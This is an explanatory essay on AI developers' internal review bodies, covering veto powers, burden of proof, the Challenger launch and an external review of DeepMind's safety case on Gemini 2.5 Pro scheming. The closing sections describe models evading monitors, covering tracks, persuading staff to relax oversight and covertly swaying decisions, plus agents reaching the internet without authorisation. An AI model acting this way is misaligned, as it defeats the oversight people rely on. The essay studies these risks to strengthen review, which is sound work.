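# Internal review bodies that can veto the deployment of AI models

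## What a review body decides, and the difference between advice, delay and veto

An internal review body is a committee or officer, inside an AI developer or on its board of directors, that examines a model before the developer decides whether to deploy it. Some of these bodies can only comment on the plan. Others hold a veto, which means they can stop the deployment and the people in charge of the product cannot reverse that decision. Someone higher up, such as the chief executive or the board, may still be able to override the veto.

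One argument for a veto is that it gives staff a reason to run better tests and report them more fully, because they know the committee can turn down a launch over weak safety documents. It is hard to establish whether AI developers respond this way, partly because a verb like "oversee" or "review" can describe anything from reading a file to cancelling a release.

### From training to release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "frontier AI developer" to mean an organisation that designs and trains complete systems that match or exceed the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. This includes a handful of private companies and excludes firms that build products on someone else's model. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, instead defines a frontier model by computing power, as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations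 to train. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, staff reward good answers, penalise bad ones, run tests, and repeat until the results meet their specification. In system integration, engineers add the parts that turn the model into a product, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. The last two stages are deployment, and then monitoring and updates. Because the model keeps changing until late in the process, and engineers add filters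 even later, a reviewer has to know which version of which system each test result applies to.

Developers often deploy a model twice, first internally and then to outside users. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the company first, for tasks such as writing code and AI research, and some never to be released. Outsiders know little about this use. The Californian law uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, but it requires a large developer's published policy to describe a review both before deployment and before extensive internal use. A review body whose charter covers only deployment in the narrow sense would have no say over the model's use by the developer's own staff and systems.

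A developer can release a model externally by keeping it on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer can later switch off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also describes the decision to release as the last of potentially hundreds, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for checks earlier in development too. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power, and complete a full risk assessment at least before they place the model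 on the market.

### What the documents contain

Reviewers learn about a model mainly from documents that the developer's own staff write. An evaluation report describes what testers asked the model to do, with what tools, and how often it succeeded. Tests can miss abilities that the model has, so a good report also describes elicitation, which is how testers tried to get the model to perform at its best.

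A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, covering all its models, on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. A safety case concerns a single system. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given operational context, and they sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective in the sketch is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes evaluation reports, expert opinion on where the dangerous thresholds lie, and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. The case expires once improvements exceed the forecast, and the developer must then write a new one. Buhl and colleagues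 offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. A safety case adds to test results the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

The public gets a system card, a report on tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they deploy the model. They may include these summaries in the system card, and they may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A system card can therefore contain much less than the internal file. Developers who follow the European code also send the authorities a Safety and Security Model Report before release. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this report covers risk analysis,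 safeguards, model behaviour and external evaluations.

### Seven powers and one launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model called Heron to the public on a Thursday through a paid online service. Its engineers have built a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, but the filter was last tested on a version of Heron from six weeks earlier, and the training team has changed the model since. A five-member review committee notices this on Monday. The head of product wants to keep the release date.

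| Power of the committee | What it does about Heron | What happens on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Reads the file | Heron goes out at nine. The committee knows about the gap and has no channel for raising it. |
| To advise | Writes that the launch should wait for a new test | The product head reads the opinion and decides. |
| To demand more data | Orders the team to repeat the test | Heron goes out at nine, unless the rules make the launch wait for the answer. |
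| To delay | Moves the launch back by two weeks | Nothing goes out. The launch takes place two Thursdays later. |
| To approve with conditions | Allows access for 200 vetted customers until the new test is complete | Heron goes out at nine to those customers only. |
| To refuse | Rejects the release | Nothing goes out, and there is no new date. The team must return with better evidence or drop the release. |
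| To stop a model in use | Waits, and watches how the filter performs | Heron goes out at nine. If users get past the filter on Saturday, the committee withdraws the service that day. |

A committee that can only read, advise or demand data leaves the launch decision with the product head. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask who inside a company can stop a system. They don't count someone who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns.

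The value of a fixed delay depends on what the committee may do when it ends. If the new test shows that the filter fails and the committee has no further power, Heron is deployed anyway, two weeks late. If the committee may renew the delay as often as it likes, it effectively has a veto.

Conditions also depend on the power to refuse. Suppose the product head replies that 200 customers are too few and that she will open the service to everyone. The committee can then call off the launch if it has that power; otherwise, its condition was only advice. Someone must also check after Thursday that the list of customers has not grown without the committee's knowledge.

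The power to stop a model in use depends on technical means as well as rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, whether anyone can halt a system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order the halt. Heron runs on the developer's computers, so withdrawing it is technically easy, but doing so would hurt the developer's business because customers will have built it into their own work by then. Had the developer published Heron's weights, the power to withdraw it would have almost no effect, and the review body would have to rely on its decision before release.

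These powers also affect one another. Responsive regulation, a theory that Rosenbacke and colleagues apply to AI, holds that a warning has little force when its recipient knows that no order will follow. They write that bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for each time they use the strongest one. On this theory, a committee's demand for data carries more force if the committee can also refuse deployment.

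Voting rules matter as much as the wording of the charter. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a high required majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. At Heron, the effect of inaction depends on whether the committee is voting to refuse a launch or to approve it. If refusal requires four of the five votes, two members who favour the launch can let it through, but if approval requires four, two members with doubts can hold it. Rocket launches follow a stricter rule, in which controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" stops the countdown.

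### Formal and effective power

A review body's effective power is how much it changes which models are deployed, when, and with what safeguards. This can be more or less than the formal power the rules grant it.

They can come apart in the drafting. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of them. A condition for halting does not yet give anybody the power to halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 90% for having a risk committee of managers, 75% for its go/no-go protocols and 0% for naming an owner for each key risk. That developer's framework has a rule that deployment "must be restricted" if the necessary safeguards cannot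 be achieved. The rule names no one who does the restricting. Its governance board "shall oversee" operations and review escalation decisions, and from those words alone an outsider cannot tell whether the board could have kept Heron off the market. (The powers that particular developers do assign are the matter of a later section.)

A veto that the chief executive can override is still a veto, unless she is the person driving the launch, in which case the committee is advising her. The word should cover powers that can be overridden, because a company may have no internal powers that can't be. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and senior management or the board of directors can disband such a body. An external board can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is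 liability for breach. Vetoes also differ in how hard they are to override. An override is easy if the chief executive can settle the matter with a phone call. It is harder under a rule that Schuett and colleagues mention as an option, which lets the board of directors override only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record the name of whoever overrode a warning, and would have each developer publish who can override whom and which body must be told.

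In the opposite case, an adviser has no formal power, but management always takes its advice, so launches stop when it objects. Schuett and colleagues say such influence can come from an advisory board making its opinion public, its members threatening to resign, employees threatening to leave, or shareholders putting pressure on management. But management may also always agree with the adviser because the adviser has learned what management will accept and trimmed its opinions to fit, or because management consults it only on easy questions. An observer can't tell which explanation is right until the adviser gives advice that management has a strong reason to reject. Even genuine deference can end when the chief executive changes, while a written power is more likely to survive the change.

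A veto that nobody has ever used is similarly ambiguous. The product teams may repair every defect before the committee meets, the committee may not dare to refuse a launch, or the rules may define the veto's trigger so narrowly that no launch ever meets it. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat an unused and untested stop as "a claim, not a fact", and ask developers either to show that they have used or tested it under independent observation or to admit that they have not. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use the stop, rather than look for a high number of refusals, which can come from either vigilant reviewers or careless work before the review.

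The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues see this as a power held too long in reserve, and conclude that authorities must use the powers they have. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening, so inadequate powers would explain the case about as well as reluctance to use them.

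Late notice can make a veto hard to use, even when the committee's formal powers are unchanged. If Heron's committee gets the file on Wednesday afternoon, it has one evening to find grounds for refusal, and by then the company has briefed journalists and promised dates to customers. Most committees would let the launch go ahead. Not being consulted at all is worse. According to Schuett and colleagues, nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the police equipment company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. A review body that cannot call its own meetings can be bypassed in the same way.

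Too little information can limit a review body much as too little time does. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, during internal tests at OpenAI in May 2026, engineers saw AI agents communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation, but understood the wider significance only after an audit in July. A committee with full authority to halt those tests might well have seen no reason to do so in June.

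A review body can also stop a launch without refusing it, by repeatedly asking for more data. Suppose Heron's committee has no veto, but company rules require a complete file before release, and the committee decides what counts as complete. It asks for a new filter test, which takes four weeks, and when the results arrive it asks for another. This has the effect of a refusal, but the minutes contain no refusal for the chief executive to override and no reasons for the product head to dispute. To outsiders, it looks like an ordinary delay. Anyone who measures review bodies by counting their formal refusals will miss cases like this one, as well as those where a team withdraws a release after an uncomfortable question.

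### Audit, outside evaluation and regulation

Other bodies also examine AI developers, and their powers are easy to confuse. The review committee decides about a particular model, such as whether Heron may go out on Thursday, while an internal audit function examines procedure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as independent assurance, for the board, that a company's governance, risk management and controls work. Auditors can examine release gates and override controls, among other things. An auditor might review the year's launches and report that the committee received the file late in half of them, but she would not decide whether to release Heron. The roles can overlap, since Schuett and colleagues also consider giving an ethics board the job of reviewing risk management, which usually falls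 to internal audit. Combining them has an obvious drawback if the same people then assess whether their own refusals and approvals were sound.

Outside evaluators test models, or parts of them, and report what they find. Companies commission this work from METR, from Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme and deceive, and from Irregular, which studies their ability to attack computer systems. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that outside evaluators also examine how a company governs itself. An evaluator can supply the test that Heron's file lacks, and can publish the result if its contract allows, but it cannot hold the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast evaluators with bank supervisors, who are not paid by the banks they supervise and who can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product. Public funding alone does not give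 an evaluator these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with strong technical staff, but the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter remark that it has no regulation to enforce.

A regulator's power depends on the law behind it. In some countries, the regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a nuclear site or an offshore oil and gas installation, so the company's chief executive cannot override a refusal. California's law on AI developers relies on disclosure. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use, and violations carry civil penalties.

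The European code also asks developers to keep such roles apart inside the company. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists five levels at which a developer must allocate responsibility for risk: the management body in its supervisory function (or another independent body, such as a council), the management body in its executive function, the operational teams, any internal assurance providers, such as auditors, and any external ones. A review body could sit at more than one of these levels. Executives on a review body may report to the same chief executive whose launch they are judging. A board committee can outrank the chief executive, but its members will usually know less about the model and meet less often.

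## Refusing because safety has not been shown

Heron's committee doesn't know whether the filter works on the current version of the model. If it turns down the launch for that reason, it refuses because the documents do not show that Heron is safe enough, although Heron may well be. To refuse because Heron is dangerous, the committee would need more evidence, such as a test in which people got past the filter and obtained help with a weapon.

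The product team has to do different work after each kind of refusal. If evidence is missing, the engineers repeat the test and may release the same model with the same filter two weeks later. If the filter has failed, they have to repair it, retrain the model or drop the release. If Heron was safe all along, refusing it as dangerous is a mistake, but refusing it for lack of evidence may still be correct, because in that case the committee never claimed that the filter was broken.

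The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In that case, Heron stays off the market if the product head has to show that it is safe, but is released if the committee has to show that it is dangerous. The burden makes no difference when the evidence is strong in either direction. It is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. A company could place the burden on the product head but let her meet it with a single passed test.

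### When a release pays

Simple decision theory gives one way to set the standard. Suppose that a safe release of Heron is worth B, an unsafe one costs L, and keeping the model back is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability that Heron is unsafe, the average result of releasing it is

(1 − p)B − pL

The average gain is above zero only when p < B/(B + L). If L is 19 times B, the threshold is 5%. With B at $10 million and L at $190 million, a 3% chance that Heron is unsafe gives an average gain of $4 million. A 10% chance gives an average loss of $10 million, even though Heron is 90% likely to be safe.

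If a committee's members agreed on the probability of harm, p, they could decide by comparing it with the threshold. In practice, one member may put the risk at 1% and another at 15%, and the evidence in the file may not be enough to tell who is right. The decision then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

The calculation compares releasing Heron with never releasing it, but on Monday the committee can also order the test and decide afterwards. Suppose the test is always right and waiting for it costs c. Testing first yields (1 − p)(B − c) on average, which is better than launching at once whenever p > c/(c + L). If two weeks' delay costs $400,000, that threshold is about 0.2%. At a 3% risk, launching on Thursday is worth $4 million on average and testing first is worth $9.3 million. A less reliable test would justify less waiting, but when a delay costs far less than a disaster,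 a committee can still have good reason to refuse a launch that is probably safe.

B and L often fall on different people. If the developer receives half the benefit of Heron and bears a tenth of the loss, its own threshold is 5/(5 + 19), or about 21%. It would then gain on average from a release with a 15% chance of being unsafe, while society as a whole would lose. A reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a good product has the opposite incentive. Her personal threshold is close to zero, and the people who would have benefited from Heron lose out because of her caution. A charter can tell the committee to count gains and losses to outsiders, but it can't easily remove these incentives.

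Neither quantity is well known for AI. The benefit of a release depends on what users could get from a rival's model, and there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the loss. The harms that developers set out to prevent also vary widely in size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. These figures define which harms count and are not forecasts, but losses of such different sizes lead to very different thresholds. For a release worth $1 billion, the threshold is 50% if L is $1 billion and about 0.5% if L is $200 billion.

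Competition complicates the estimate further. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, reasoning that its own would then prevent less harm. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. But a rival's release can also reduce the benefit of releasing one's own model. The formula depends only on the ratio of L to B, so if both fall by half, the threshold does not change.

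### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, took testimony from the engineers and managers who had argued the night before about whether to launch.

A contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The Commission explained that gas pressure had to push the first ring into place very early in ignition, before the same pressure widened the gap the ring was meant to close. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

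Since December 1982, NASA had listed the joint sealed by the rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On a later flight, hot gas got past a first ring and eroded the second. In July 1985, after that flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on an unresolved problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

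On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would fall to around 20°F overnight. That evening they joined a conference call with Marshall and the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Lund's engineers had some evidence that cold was harmful. After the 53°F flight, in January 1985, they had found jet-black grease between the rings, along an arc of 80 degrees in one booster and 110 degrees in the other. They also had laboratory results on how slowly cold rings sprang back. But soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F too. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Lund recommended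 against launching because he lacked evidence that it was safe. He later told investigators that they did not know how much further below 53°F they could go.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. With such a rule, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Whatever its formal powers were, Thiokol could therefore in effect veto the launch at that point.

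Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the photographs and sketches again, but stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Back on the call, Thiokol described the temperature data as inconclusive and recommended launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

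Lund told the Commission that Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find it. Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch to the end, described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible because five of the seals held during the flight, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

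Both men spoke after the disaster, but their agreement is more credible because they had ended the night on opposite sides of the decision. Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Commission that Thiokol was directed to reassess its data. Mulloy denied it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

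The two sides also had different delays in mind. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, but Mulloy was thinking of a delay until April. Even a very small chance of disaster justifies waiting a few hours, but it takes a larger chance to justify waiting months.

Nobody on the call knew how strong the evidence of danger was. The managers looked only at the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and the temperatures of those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. However, choosing the dividing line after seeing the data tends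 to overstate the pattern. At launch the air was at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch, according to extracts from the report in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis. A manager who had to argue that launching in the cold was safe would probably have cited the undamaged flights, since they were the best evidence for launching, and might then have noticed that none of them had launched in cold weather.

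The Commission itself criticized the burden of proof in connection with a different hazard, the ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not predict where the ice would go at ignition. The Commission judged Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but added that NASA seemed to want the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe rather than safe. It found that the ice did not cause the accident.

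*The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan and first published in 1996, explains the launch differently. According to Psych Safety, a site that summarises safety research, Vaughan argues that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they believed to be at risk. NASA and Thiokol had gone through what she calls the normalization of deviance. The designers had expected no O-ring damage. When some appeared, engineers studied it, declared it acceptable and flew again, then judged the next damage against the level they had just accepted. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the Commission's report had at first suggested to her "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the rules.

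Vaughan's critics think her account excuses too much. Allinson complains in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that it turns the launch into routine business by administrators who were only following procedure. The Commission also found that Marshall had broken at least one rule by not reporting launch constraints to the next level up, as NASA required. Yet it recorded the drift that Vaughan describes. Feynman called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little.

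The two explanations call for different remedies. If pressure from a customer reversed a sound judgement, a reviewer free of that pressure would have stopped the launch. If the standard had gradually loosened, a reviewer who had approved the earlier flights might have approved this one in good faith. A review body can guard against such loosening by writing down its threshold before it sees the results and comparing each model with that threshold instead of with the last model it approved.

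### Capabilities that a developer cannot rule out

AI developers have put the burden of proof on the claim of safety at least when classifying what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. OpenAI says it has similarly treated models as over a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it.

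One reason is that tests can miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The classification has large consequences for models that can attack computer systems. Under the April 2025 framework, a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets has High capability. A model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help has Critical capability. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model to the public. It promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

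A developer can still release a model that it treats as High when in doubt. It pays for extra safeguards and some users put up with more refusals, but this is usually a much smaller loss than giving up the model, so even a modest chance that the model is dangerous can justify it. Treating a model as Critical when in doubt is a much greater burden, which gives a developer more reason to argue that the doubt is too small to count. OpenAI does not say how small a doubt can be ignored. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if automated tests stay under marks set in advance, so how cautious the rule is depends on where those marks are set.

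Once a developer assumes that a model can cause serious harm, the case for deploying it depends entirely on the safeguards. On paper, OpenAI still requires safety to be shown at this stage. The advisory group recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it can ask for more evaluation if it isn't. But OpenAI does not quantify how confident the group must be, and its leadership can decide without the group. Under the later governance framework, OpenAI withholds a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels and can deploy it if the risk falls within them. The framework does not specify what happens when nobody can tell whether the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding.

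The lower-bound argument should apply in reverse to safeguards. A filter's measured strength is an upper bound, because more skilled or more patient attackers may succeed where testers failed. OpenAI asks for safeguards against "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, which leaves out routes nobody has thought of. After release, the burden also appears to shift to showing that there is a problem, since OpenAI says it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

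The same shift can happen before release without anyone deciding on it. Suppose Heron's committee assumes, as a precaution, that the model could help with a biological weapon, but accepts the six-week-old filter test because nobody has shown that the filter has stopped working. The committee has then been strict about what Heron can do but lenient about the filter, which is the only thing keeping the public from using that ability.

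### The objection that nothing is ever shown to be safe

No developer can prove that a model will never cause serious harm, so a rule that demands proof of safety seems to forbid every release. This objection is sound if the rule demands certainty. A side that has to prove its case beyond all doubt will lose, whatever the evidence. This happened to Thiokol's engineers, and it would happen to Heron's product head if the committee asked her for a guarantee.

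The argument over the ice before the Challenger launch shows how easily people confuse certainty with a reasonable standard. Robert Glaysher of Rockwell told the Commission that he first told NASA his company "could not 100 percent assure" a safe flight, then quickly corrected this to say that it could not assure one. A NASA engineering director remembered the first version and did not take it as a refusal. Nobody could have given 100 percent assurance for any shuttle flight, so the first version was no particular reason to stop this one. The corrected version was a reason, because it concerned the ice on the tower that morning.

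A workable rule requires a stated level of confidence that the model is safe for a stated use. Engineers in older industries already define safety cases this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a definition under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Thiokol's first recommendation also had this form, since it named a temperature at which the company would agree to fly. Heron's file might support access for 200 vetted customers but not a public launch.

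A developer may still be unable to show that a model meets a stated limit on risk. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. Showing with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a model meets it would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The confidence therefore has to come largely from reasons to expect the model to be safe. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. They criticise recent work on AI safety cases for treating a model as safe when its developer has looked for problems before deployment and found none. They want the safety argument to begin much earlier, for instance with training choices that limit a model's ability to help with weapons.

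If nobody yet knows how to show that a kind of model is safe, a rule that requires developers to show it acts as a ban. OpenAI's policy on Critical models, for example, stops development until the company can say what adequate safeguards would be. Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on how much damage the model could do. The standard would be absurd for a model that could do little damage, but if a model could attack critical systems unaided, the threshold may be so low that stopping is right until someone finds a way to meet it.

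## What counts as weak documentation

A committee that refuses a release for lack of evidence has to say what evidence is missing. Gaps can be hard to spot, because a long file of passed tests may still omit the hazard that matters or support a slightly different claim from the one it opens with. Safety engineers look for such gaps by breaking the safety case into steps and checking each one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

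Many engineers write safety cases in the claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) format. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or some other record. An argument is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim, or the reason several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

Suppose the top claim in Heron's file is that the released service will not give the public useful help with biological weapons. The product team might support it with three smaller claims: that the filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in a test, that those requests resemble what a determined user would send, and that the test used the same model and filter as Thursday's release. The test report supports the 99% figure but does not show that the requests were realistic. The third claim is false because the training team has changed Heron since the test.

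Even if all three claims were true, they would not be enough to establish the top claim. If the filter lets through 1% of requests at random, a user who sends 100 variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The team would have to explain why that is acceptable, for instance because the service suspends an account after a few blocked requests.

AI safety cases sometimes don't explain how their evidence supports their claims. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer that shows it followed its own safety framework must also justify the framework, by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

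A reviewer searches the case for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if true. At Heron, one defeater is that the latest training may have taught the model to phrase dangerous answers in ways the filter does not recognise. The team can answer it with a new test, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt open and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

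In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company. In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published their findings from an external review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

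The six team members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, modeled the system, worked out ways the system could cause harm, and weighed the test results. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

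DeepMind claims that a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness here means that the model knows enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge. DeepMind then claims, based on tests, that the model it tested lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the model could not cause severe harm through misalignment, and this conclusion would hold even if one set of tests turned out to be wrong.

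That safety margin depends on a model needing both abilities to cause severe harm. If one were enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. Barrett and colleagues think one may be enough. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find what it needs in the documents that staff give it, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They also describe cases that require neither ability, so tests of stealth and awareness would not rule them out. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access to live systems, and a colleague might approve its faulty change.

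Barrett and colleagues could not tell exactly what harm DeepMind claimed to rule out, because the safety case does not define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers defined it themselves so they could continue, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The top claim was also broader than its supporting argument, because it was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, while the text dealt only with harm through scheming.

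DeepMind also did not describe the system it was vouching for. Its tests mostly examined the model by itself, but a model in use has instructions, memory, tools and permissions, with monitors and people watching it. The team's own description had eleven components, and DeepMind had tested one. The others matter because memory can let a model learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and software that links its actions can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. "Internal deployment" was unclear as well, since it could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

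DeepMind set the bar for stealth so high because of an analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill to do so. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing the two. They offered counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.

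The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Both it and the CrowdStrike outage were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. The outage still counts against the premise, because a saboteur could have submitted the same update and called it a mistake. DeepMind also acknowledged that models work faster than employees and may produce more code than people can check. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught.

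To weigh a test result, the team asked whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A model without situational awareness will nearly always fail a test of it, but a model that has it might also fail because it uses tools badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without the ability fails 95% of the time and a model with it fails 60% of the time. A reviewer who starts at even odds and sees one failure should then be 61% confident that the model lacks the ability. Nine independent failures would raise this to 98%, but nine failures on near-copies of one test, all for the same reason, would leave it close to 61%.

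DeepMind's evidence had a similar weakness. Nine of its eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. Barrett and colleagues considered only two of its five stealth tests good evidence, one on covering tracks and one on getting forbidden content past a monitor. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these behaviours in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They gave no numerical estimates because they considered them too subjective. The two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise more useful than its output.

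The case also had no firm expiry date. DeepMind extended it to the model's immediate successors for four months but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. During those months, the company would be trying to improve its models' planning and awareness of context to make its products more useful, and those improvements could invalidate the case.

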